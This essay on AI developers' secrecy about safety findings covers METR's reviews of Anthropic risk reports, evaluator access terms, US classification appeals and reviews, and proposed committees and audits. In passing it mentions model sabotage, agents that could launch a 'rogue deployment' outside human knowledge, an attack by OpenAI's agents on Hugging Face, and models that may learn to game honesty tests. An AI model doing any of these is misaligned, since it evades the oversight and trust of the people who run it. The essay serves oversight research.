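| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | METR found them justified on balance |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | METR read the unredacted report and summarised the redactions |
| Research automation, in Anthropic's February risk report | May 2026 | METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but much of the underlying evidence was not public |
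| Risks from AI agents inside four companies | Assessed February to March 2026 | Companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment, in Anthropic's August risk report | October 2026 | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Research automation, in the same August report | November 2026 | METR described every important redaction |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic | November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

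In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". It also reported some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and took this as a sign that there might be more. It thought several smaller claims in the report were weak without further experiments. Anthropic revised the report, and METR published reviews of both versions, so readers could see what the company had changed after criticism.

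The review of the February report shows that a document with few redactions can still contain too little evidence. METR wrote that, based on that report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

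METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Someone who saw only the published total could not have caught this mistake. But METR needed no secret data for its most important objection, which was that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's November assessment, six months later, was about that kind of acceleration.

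METR assessed AI agents inside four competing companies and could read the raw reasoning of the companies' most capable internal models. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. The companies let METR study some of their most sensitive systems and publish this unwelcome conclusion with most of the important evidence.

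The subject of a review probably explains much of the difference. Evidence about what a model might do wrong comes mostly from tests, which a company can often describe without revealing how it trains its models. Evidence about the speed of research comes from the training methods themselves, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. If this explanation is right, the public will find it hardest to check claims about how fast AI is advancing. But METR has done only a handful of such reviews, most of them about one company, and the terms of access also changed between them.

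### Can evaluators stand in for the public?

Anthropic hopes that evaluators with deep access will come to understand its systems as well as the company does, and will share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. METR's record partly supports this hope. METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public, and it found the survey error because it had access to non-public material. Its staff have also spent weeks testing how AI agents are monitored at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found weaknesses that outsiders could hardly have looked for.

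METR also had no obvious bias toward its November conclusion, since according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial speed-up. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. A demand for full publication might have led Anthropic to refuse access, leaving the public with only the August statement that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

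In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that an evaluator's judgement cannot replace published evidence. Outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should not have to trust them on difficult scientific questions. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and when experts disagree about how to interpret a test, a confidential verdict from one group does little to resolve it.

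Cotra also points out that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could choose the friendlier evaluator. Scientists outside the industry also have different incentives, because a catastrophe could harm them as much as anyone but they gain less than company staff do from faster progress.

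Cotra doesn't expect complete openness. She points to METR's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as she can. Readers of the speed-up assessment are in a much weaker position.

METR has openly described how its need for good relationships with companies affects its work. In its report on agents inside four companies, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices could have hidden something useful, such as one company having much weaker safeguards than the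 others. METR also sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The November assessment raised similar problems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust METR, but they don't remove the pressure. An evaluator paid by Anthropic would have a worse conflict, but METR doesn't depend on such payments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to a funding notice listed in METR's *Updates*.

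Secrets shared with evaluators can also be stolen from them. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company that shares its training data with several evaluators has to trust the security of each one, so it is reasonable to limit what they take away or to let them work on the company's own computers.

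Evaluators are therefore a good substitute for the public in only some tasks. They can check whether a published figure matches the company's data. They can also report that a company has probably crossed a threshold, if the company can't remove the verdict. They are less reliable when the evidence is ambiguous, because other experts can't test their interpretation. They also can't help other researchers build on a secret method, because they can't share it.

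### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

How well an evaluator can represent the public depends on its agreement with the company. Anthropic announced its current arrangement in October 2026, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* the following month.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with other organisations in lesser roles | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
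| Access | Employee-like for METR, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto, while the others have more limited rights | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives one organisation, METR, unusually broad access. METR's evaluators can look around, so they may notice issues that nobody thought to include in an agreement. But the public then depends heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but they are less useful as a check on METR because they have weaker rights to publish.

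OpenAI has spread the work among four organisations. If two of them studied the same question and disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous. But if each studies a separate subject, the public gets only one opinion on each. The agreed scope can also leave gaps between those subjects, and a company that negotiates it may steer the evaluators away from its weakest point.

OpenAI's right to request a delay could be harmless or serious, depending on who makes the final decision and how long the delay can last. A few weeks to fix a security hole would be reasonable, but a delay that lasted until after a model's release would keep the findings from the public when they were most needed.

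Neither company can suppress a report by an evaluator with full publication rights, which is a clear improvement on the older terms that required approval. A company can still keep much of a report from the public by redacting it, as happened in the November assessment. METR had started that assessment two months before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, so later assessments will be a better test of whether redactions are "narrow". An agreement could define "narrow" more precisely by requiring the company to justify each redaction separately and to offer a less detailed version of what it removed.

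### Methods that other researchers cannot use

A developer that keeps safety methods secret may force others to repeat its work. Suppose four developers each have three researchers spend six months on a safeguard that cannot work. If one developer published its failure before the other three started, those three would save a total of 54 months of researchers' time. Some repetition is useful because it tests whether a result holds up, but the teams cannot compare their results if nobody publishes.

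Mistakes can also last longer when research is withheld, because a company's own reviewers often share its assumptions and use the same tools. An outside researcher might try a method on a different model and find that it works only on the one it was designed for. Outside testing is especially important for a method that seems to make models honest, because the models may have learned to pass the honesty test instead.

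Cotra's case for publishing evidence includes a practical version of this argument. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models safely, but these documents often lack the detail they need. Legal and social obstacles make it difficult to share that detail privately, and attempts to do so have run into trouble, so companies learn from their competitors mainly through publication. She thinks the industry cannot develop common safety standards until companies know what the others do and whether it works.

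A developer that withholds a method's details so that it doesn't speed up rivals can still describe what it tried, how it measured success and where the method failed. But other researchers might need the code to build on a method that worked.

There is little direct evidence of how much research the field loses in this way. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and compared the output of five leading AI companies with that of six American universities. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, with less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. The study recommends giving outside researchers more access to data from models in use.

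The study covers only published work, so it can't be used to measure how much the companies kept secret. Their researchers may have stopped studying bias, or may have studied it and not published the results. The study supports the narrower concern that outsiders will find it hard to study a subject if companies neither publish on it nor share their data, because the companies hold most of the data about how people use their models.

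Navaie's pilot study of alignment papers, mentioned earlier in connection with disclosure, looked for independent verification and found none in any of the ten papers. The upper bound on the true rate was 27.8%. This matches the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples. When a researcher finds no cases among *n* papers, its upper limit at 95% confidence is:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

With ten papers, the limit is 3.84 divided by 13.84, or 27.8%. The pilot is therefore compatible with outsiders verifying none of the field's papers, or more than a quarter of them. To bring the limit down to 5%, Navaie would have needed to find no verification in 73 papers. The calculation also assumes that the papers were a random sample.

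Even a larger sample with the same result would not show that secrecy was the cause. Researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, and they may lack the money or computing power to do so even when the code is public. To separate these explanations, a study could compare how often other teams tried to reproduce papers that released their code and data with how often they tried to reproduce similar papers that did not. If openness made no difference, developers would have to do more than publish, such as paying outsiders to repeat their most important experiments.

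## Who should review the tiers

Most of the people who lose from an unnecessary restriction work outside the company and have no say in it. Inside the company, the person who could lift the restriction is often the one who imposed it. The company therefore needs somebody else to check both single decisions, such as keeping one test result secret, and the rules behind them, such as restricting every result from an unreleased model. It needs both checks because a bad rule will keep producing bad decisions even if some are overturned, and a review of the rules every few years doesn't help a researcher who needs one result this month.

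### Appeals against a single decision

A US government employee who loses a challenge to a classification can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Under the rules, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, the employee can also go to the panel if the agency hasn't answered an internal appeal within 90 days. The panel won't take a case while a federal court is considering the same information, or if someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in the past two years. According to CustomsMobile's *Notification of decision and prohibition on adverse action*, one counterintelligence office's reply to a challenge must tell the employee that nobody may retaliate and that the panel hears appeals.

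Outsiders use a separate procedure, mandatory declassification review, and must appeal within the agency before they go to ISCAP. They can also go to ISCAP if the agency doesn't answer in time.

The panel has members from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. Staff of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) check each appeal, prepare it for discussion and organise monthly meetings.

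The panel can overrule any agency and releases at least part of most documents it reviews, but it reviews very few. The fiscal 2022 figures are from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Annual Report to the President* (2023), and the 2024 figures are from the office's later report.

| Appeals from outsiders | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the panel | 21 | 14 |
| Closed for administrative reasons | 10 | 44 |
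| Newly received | 19 | 34 |
| Still pending | Over 1,200 | About 1,200 |

At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide the pending appeals. Administrative closures shorten the queue faster, but the appellant gets no ruling on whether the secrecy is justified. Even counting closures, the queue shrank by only about 24 appeals in 2024, and at that rate clearing it would take another 50 years.

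Lack of staff is one cause. ISOO had about 20 people in 2023, and the panel was only one of their duties. But staffing doesn't explain everything, because in 2024 agencies reported the equivalent of 23 full-time employees working on declassification for the panel, and the panel decided fewer than 23 appeals.

The backlog also grows because agencies miss deadlines and a few people file most of the appeals. More than half of the pending appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline, so the panel often has to start the review from the beginning. In 2022, three people accounted for over two-thirds of the backlog, and six for nearly 80%. Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, wanted the panel to favour cases of high public interest so that "a handful of habitual requesters" could not monopolise it.

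In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) issued new procedures for the panel. The panel's staff will look for cases where one ruling on a type of information could settle many appeals. The panel can also vote to send cases back to agencies that never decided them, and its staff will track whether the agencies then decide them. ISOO will require agencies to confirm that they have added the panel's rulings to their classification guides, and inspectors will check. This last change could matter most, because a successful appeal would then change the agency's rules. But sending a case back to an agency that has ignored it for years helps only if the agency faces consequences for ignoring it again.

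A right of appeal is therefore weak unless someone has the time to hear appeals and a reason to finish them. If staff at an AI company filed 60 appeals a year and each took a reviewer one day, the reviews would take about a quarter of one person's working time. To give reviewers a reason to finish, the company could set a 30-day limit, after which an undecided appeal would go to an outside reviewer. If the material could not help anyone cause serious harm, the restriction could instead end when the limit passed.

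The panel's membership is harder to copy. An official from the State Department can read a Defense Department secret because the two departments aren't competitors. If a company invited a rival's staff to review a secret training method, it would give the method away. The company's reviewers would have to come from evaluators, universities or public bodies, or be former employees with no stake in a competitor.

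### Reviewing the rules every five years

The Obama administration's executive order introduced the Fundamental Classification Guidance Review, a check on the classification rules. At least every five years, agencies that can make original classification decisions must check that their guides are current and accurate and identify information that no longer needs protection. Agencies completed reviews in 2012, 2017 and 2022, so the next is due in 2027.

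The total for 2012 comes from the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). The figures for later rounds cover individual agencies.

| Round | Agency | Guides at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25 agencies together | 3,103 | 869 cancelled or consolidated |
| 2017 | Navy | 936 | 421 left |
| 2017 | Army | 486 | 77 cancelled |
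| 2017 | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 189 | 29 cancelled |
| 2017 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 73 | 12 cancelled, 1 consolidated |
| 2022 | Defense Department | 2,139 | 283 cancelled, 92 consolidated or replaced |

Agencies cancelled or consolidated 28% of their guides in the first round, but a cancelled guide does not necessarily mean fewer secrets. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long criticised excessive secrecy, noted in *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* that cancelling the guide for a programme that has ended may change nothing. The same is true if another guide contains the same instructions. DARPA, the Joint Staff and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency said they had declassified nothing. ISOO had asked agencies to estimate how much information would no longer be secret, but the Defense Department's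 report didn't include an estimate.

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, declassified two categories of information, including the fact that a given company builds its satellites. Small changes like these can lead to larger ones. In 2008 officials declassified only the fact that the office used radar satellites, which led in 2012 to the release of many records about one that flew in 1964.

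FAS (2017) described the second round as mainly housekeeping, since agencies had mostly cancelled guides for finished programmes and technology no longer in use. It still saw some value in this, because nobody can use a cancelled guide to justify a new secret. It also reported that agencies had made fewer original classification decisions in each year from 2014 to 2016 than in any earlier year on record. The fall is encouraging, but a retired intelligence official told FAS that the counts were hopelessly inaccurate. Original decisions could also fall without a drop in the far larger number of documents that repeat old ones.

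The number of guides also seems to grow back between reviews. The Navy had 988 guides in 2012 and eliminated 248, which should have left 740, but it began the 2017 round with 936. The Army went from 345 after its cuts to 486. Guides may have been counted slightly differently in the two rounds, but deleting old guides evidently doesn't stop staff from writing new ones.

The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reports four changes to how long information stays secret across more than 2,000 guides, and three of those made it longer. Reviewers had to consider whether each restriction lasted too long, but they removed none of the exemptions from automatic declassification. It is more likely that officials tidied up their guides without seriously questioning the decisions in them, many of which their own offices had made, than that nearly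 every date was already right.

A June 2022 report on the Pentagon's classification system by its inspector general, who audits the department from within but does not run its programmes, also supports this explanation. The main recommendation, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022), was that the heads of the department's components should account for all their guides and review them immediately. The inspector general warned that too much secrecy hides programmes from people who need to understand them, and too little gives information to an adversary. During the first round, FAS's *Fundamental Review Yields Reduction in Scope of Secrecy* had suggested that involving the inspector general would make the agencies' own review more effective.

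Self-review can work better when users of the rules take part. In 2017, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, merged all its classification guides into one searchable online guide. Any employee can propose a change through the online tool. A working group from across the agency considers the proposals, and the agency updates the guide about every six months. For each restricted item, the guide explains the value of protecting it, the damage disclosure could do, and, where possible, how to discuss the subject without revealing secrets. An AI company could easily adopt all of these practices.

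The Defense Department also considered writing a single guide for artificial intelligence but decided against it. Its AI office thought maintaining the guide would slow down the work because the field moved too fast and projects varied too much. It added that the existence of an AI capability can be sensitive even when the data and algorithms behind it are not. The office recommended a short set of principles for the whole department, with detailed rules for each programme. The same arrangement would suit a developer, with a few lasting principles that outsiders review once a year and specific entries that change with each model.

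### The Energy Department's review of nuclear secrets

In 1995 the Energy Department, under Secretary Hazel O'Leary, began a more thorough review of its rules on nuclear secrets. About 50 specialists from the department, its laboratories and other agencies divided into seven groups by subject and went through the rules topic by topic. The department also invited public comments. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had recommended that the department build high fences around narrow areas, which meant protecting the most dangerous information more strictly and releasing much of the rest.

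The specialists finished their report in early 1997, and the department then declassified dozens of categories of information. This result is more meaningful than a count of cancelled guides, because declassifying a category removes the reason for secrecy from every document that was secret only on that ground. Some of those documents still needed review before release.

The specialists were only partly outsiders. Most had security clearances and worked in or near the nuclear weapons programme, so they probably shared many of its assumptions. But they were not simply approving their own offices' decisions, and they knew enough physics to say which details would help someone build a bomb. It is hard to say how much of the review's success came from its method, because the secretary also wanted results. Under a less interested secretary, the same specialists might have written a report that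 nobody acted on.

An AI company could do the equivalent by having experts in biology, security and machine learning examine each category of restricted finding. These reviewers should be able to recommend tighter protection as well as release. If they can only loosen restrictions, the security staff whose help they need will see them as opponents.

### People who can restrict but never do

A review of the rules should also cover the list of people who may make original decisions. In its 2024 inspections, ISOO found an agency where several officials with this authority had not classified or declassified anything in over a decade, and the agency had no classification guide. It found a similar case at another agency, and concluded that many officials across the government who hold this authority do not need it.

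These officials made no decisions, so they created no unnecessary secrets, but someone who has not made a decision in ten years may make the next one badly. Their presence on the list also suggests that nobody checks it. The total has barely changed, from 1,638 officials in fiscal 2022 to 1,661 in 2024. Agencies can cut the number sharply when someone asks them to. During the 2017 review, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it would go from 147 officials to 21.

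A company could let the authority to restrict documents lapse after a year without use. It would also have to keep a list of who holds that authority, so that not everyone with editing rights can restrict a document.

### What developers have said about their own procedures

AI developers have published much more about how they test models than about how they decide what to release. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) cites a 2022 account of a DeepMind review committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. It also notes that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. The public learned of Google DeepMind's later policy change, including a reported six-month wait for some papers, from journalists.

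Anthropic and OpenAI have described what their outside evaluators may publish. But no leading developer appears to have published its full rules for withholding safety findings, the names of the people who apply them, or the number of findings it has restricted. Some may have good internal procedures, but outsiders can't tell, including researchers deciding which company to join.

Publishing the procedure would reveal almost nothing dangerous. A company could say who decides, on what grounds, how long a decision takes and how to appeal, without describing any restricted finding.

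### Navaie's committee

Navaie's code for safety research, which includes the four-level disclosure ladder, also requires a committee to approve each restriction. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an expert from outside the organisation. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the subject is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer if the researchers claim to reduce the risk of catastrophe or deception by an AI system. If the company will rely on that claim to deploy a model, Navaie requires a permanent committee that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

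The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Whether redaction, less detailed data or controlled access would reduce the danger enough.
4. Which level of the disclosure ladder applies.
5. The date or event that will lead to a new decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The members' names appear in both the publication and the public log so that critics know whom to address. Anyone can argue that the restriction is too broad or past its review date, or that the committee was not independent enough. A new committee then decides, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

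### Catastrophic-risk review boards

Wasil and colleagues propose a board of a company's own staff, with at least one person from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Before the company publishes a significant paper or shares a model, the board considers how doing so might affect the risk of catastrophe. It can recommend publishing everything, only part, or nothing. Each company decides whether the recommendation is binding.

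The board would first skim the abstract, because most papers plainly pose no such risk. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to examine only 3 to 10 major decisions in full. They suggest a limit of about two weeks for each. They also encourage researchers to consult the board before starting a project, when it is easier to change the plan than after they have written the paper.

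Wasil and colleagues pair the board with a private archive. Researchers who hold back a dangerous finding would store a time-stamped copy there with their reasons, and publish both when another team announces the same result. This would give them some credit for being first. In the 17th century, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram to secure the same kind of credit. If nobody else published within a set time, the researchers could publish the finding themselves. Wasil and colleagues recognise that this could delay useful safety findings, and suggest letting researchers argue for an exemption.

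### How the designs hold up

The two bodies catch different mistakes. A catastrophic-risk board reviews papers that someone wants to release, so it can stop a dangerous publication but never sees a harmless finding that nobody proposed to publish. Navaie's committee can stop unnecessary secrecy because it reviews restrictions, but it would miss a release that nobody thought to question.

| Test | Navaie's committee | The board of Wasil and colleagues |
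|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | One or more outsiders, but a researcher judges their own work | All members work for the company |
| Speed | No deadline | About two weeks |
| Leaks | Outsiders see secret material, and the log shows that it exists | Material stays inside the company |
| Capture by management | Named members and a partly new panel on appeal | Managers can ignore the advice or punish the adviser |

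Conflicts of interest are more serious for the board. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation if they advised against a paper that the company's leaders were excited about. Members would face equally strong pressure if they wanted to publish a paper that embarrassed the company. On Navaie's committee, the lead researcher usually wants to publish, which balances the caution of the others. But a researcher whose method failed may welcome a reason not to publish. The researcher should explain the work to the committee but not vote.

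The main weakness of Navaie's design is that it is slow. If a company restricted 400 documents a year and three people spent two hours on each, the committee would use 2,400 hours, more than one person's working year. The solution is to have the committee approve entries in the classification guide rather than every document that follows from them. A guide with 40 entries would then take 240 hours. The committee would also need a deadline, and the board's two weeks seems reasonable for most findings. In an emergency, one named person could impose a restriction for those two weeks, after which it would end unless the committee agreed.

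Outside review increases the risk of leaks, but a company can reduce that risk by having reviewers work on its own computers, as with evaluators. Reviewers often don't need the most dangerous details. To decide whether a set of attack prompts should stay secret, a reviewer needs to know how well the prompts work and on which models, and might look at only a few of them.

Capture is harder to prevent because it can happen slowly. If a company chooses and pays its outside reviewer each year, a reviewer who often votes for release may not get another contract, even without a threat. Navaie's public signatures help, since a reviewer who approves every restriction will have a visible record. Replacing the whole committee for appeals would be safer, because half the original members might be enough to block a change.

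The company could also give up control over some appointments. The president and congressional leaders share the appointments to the Public Interest Declassification Board, so nobody chooses all its members. A developer might let its safety researchers elect one reviewer and an outside evaluator choose another. But the Board's history shows that independent appointments aren't enough. It can only make recommendations, it relies on ISOO's staff, and it was still asking for stable funding of its own in its latest report. Company reviewers would need a budget fixed in advance for several years, and the power to end a restriction unless the chief executive overruled them in writing.

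A company that does all this alone takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences could require such reviews before accepting safety papers, that funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for independent checks, and that regulators could write similar requirements into their codes. Conferences have little power over findings that companies never submit, so regulation would probably do more to change what companies withhold.

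### An audit of 400 withheld items

Appeals reveal only the restrictions that someone bothers to contest. The random sample suggested earlier for measuring over-withholding would also include uncontested restrictions, and it can show which rules are at fault. Navaie likewise recommends random checks of published research, because people can predict which work will escape attention if reviewers examine only controversial cases.

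Suppose the imaginary developer has withheld 400 findings over the past year. Outside auditors draw 60 at random and read them on the company's computers. They judge that 15 of the 60, or 25%, need not be withheld. Because they read only a sample, the true share could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range, where *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

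(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The range here is (0.282 ± 0.114) / 1.064, or about 16% to 37%, so the company is probably withholding between 63 and 149 findings without good reason. The best estimate is 100. The range is slightly too wide because the formula doesn't account for the auditors having read a sizeable part of the collection. The formula also assumes that they judged each item correctly. Two auditors should read each item separately and report how often they disagreed, and the company should be able to reply before the auditors finish.

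The result is good evidence that the company withholds too much, since even 16% is a lot. It doesn't show which of the other 340 findings the company should release, so the auditors sort the sample by the main reason the company gave for each restriction.

| Reason for withholding | Items in the sample | Need not be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 1 |
| Dangerous competition | 20 | 9 |
| The company's own security | 15 | 2 |
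| Spoiled tests | 10 | 3 |

Concern about competition accounts for 9 of the 15 mistakes. When the auditors reread those nine, they find that seven describe safety methods that failed. The company's guide told staff to restrict "all unpublished results on training methods", and staff had followed it correctly. Punishing them would be unfair and would change nothing. The company rewrites the entry instead:

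> Safety methods that failed are public. You may restrict a detail only if you can name the step it would give a competitor. That restriction ends after six months unless the committee renews it.

The company then checks every finding that it withheld because of competition. These make up a third of the sample, so there are probably about 130 in the full collection, and perhaps 60 of them should be public. Both numbers are rough, because the sample has only 20 such findings, which gives a range of 26% to 66% for the share that should be public, and because the auditors singled out this reason after seeing that it looked bad. A second sample the next year would show whether the new rule had worked. The other reasons for withholding have too few items in the sample to justify a change.

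The audit depends on a complete list, because auditors cannot sample an embarrassing finding that a manager has left off. A time-stamped archive like the one Wasil and colleagues propose would help, since auditors could compare it with the list. The archive should include results whose existence the company keeps secret.

### Checking what the company released

An audit of withheld findings can detect only excessive secrecy. If the company judged its staff by that audit alone, staff could get a perfect score by publishing everything, including instructions for an attack. The auditors therefore also have to check released findings for harm.

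Suppose the company released 600 findings in the same year, and the auditors read 60 of them and found none that were dangerous to publish. The formula used earlier for Navaie's ten papers shows that up to 6% of the released findings, or 36, could still be dangerous. If 1% were dangerous, auditors who read 60 would miss all of them more than half the time, and one dangerous release could do more harm than a hundred unnecessary restrictions.

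A simple random sample is a poor way to look for rare disasters. The auditors should read every released finding on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards, and sample the rest. They can also look for evidence that released findings have been used, for example by asking security teams whether a published technique has turned up in attacks.

If they find a dangerous release, they should tell the company first, since a public report would direct attackers to it. Deleting the page rarely helps once people have copied it, but the company can warn those who need to defend themselves and correct the rule that allowed the release. For example, the company might have published the exact prompts for defeating a safeguard as soon as its own models were safe, while the prompts still worked on two competitors' models. The guide would then need a stricter rule that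 lets staff publish such prompts only after giving other affected developers the 90-day warning suggested earlier.
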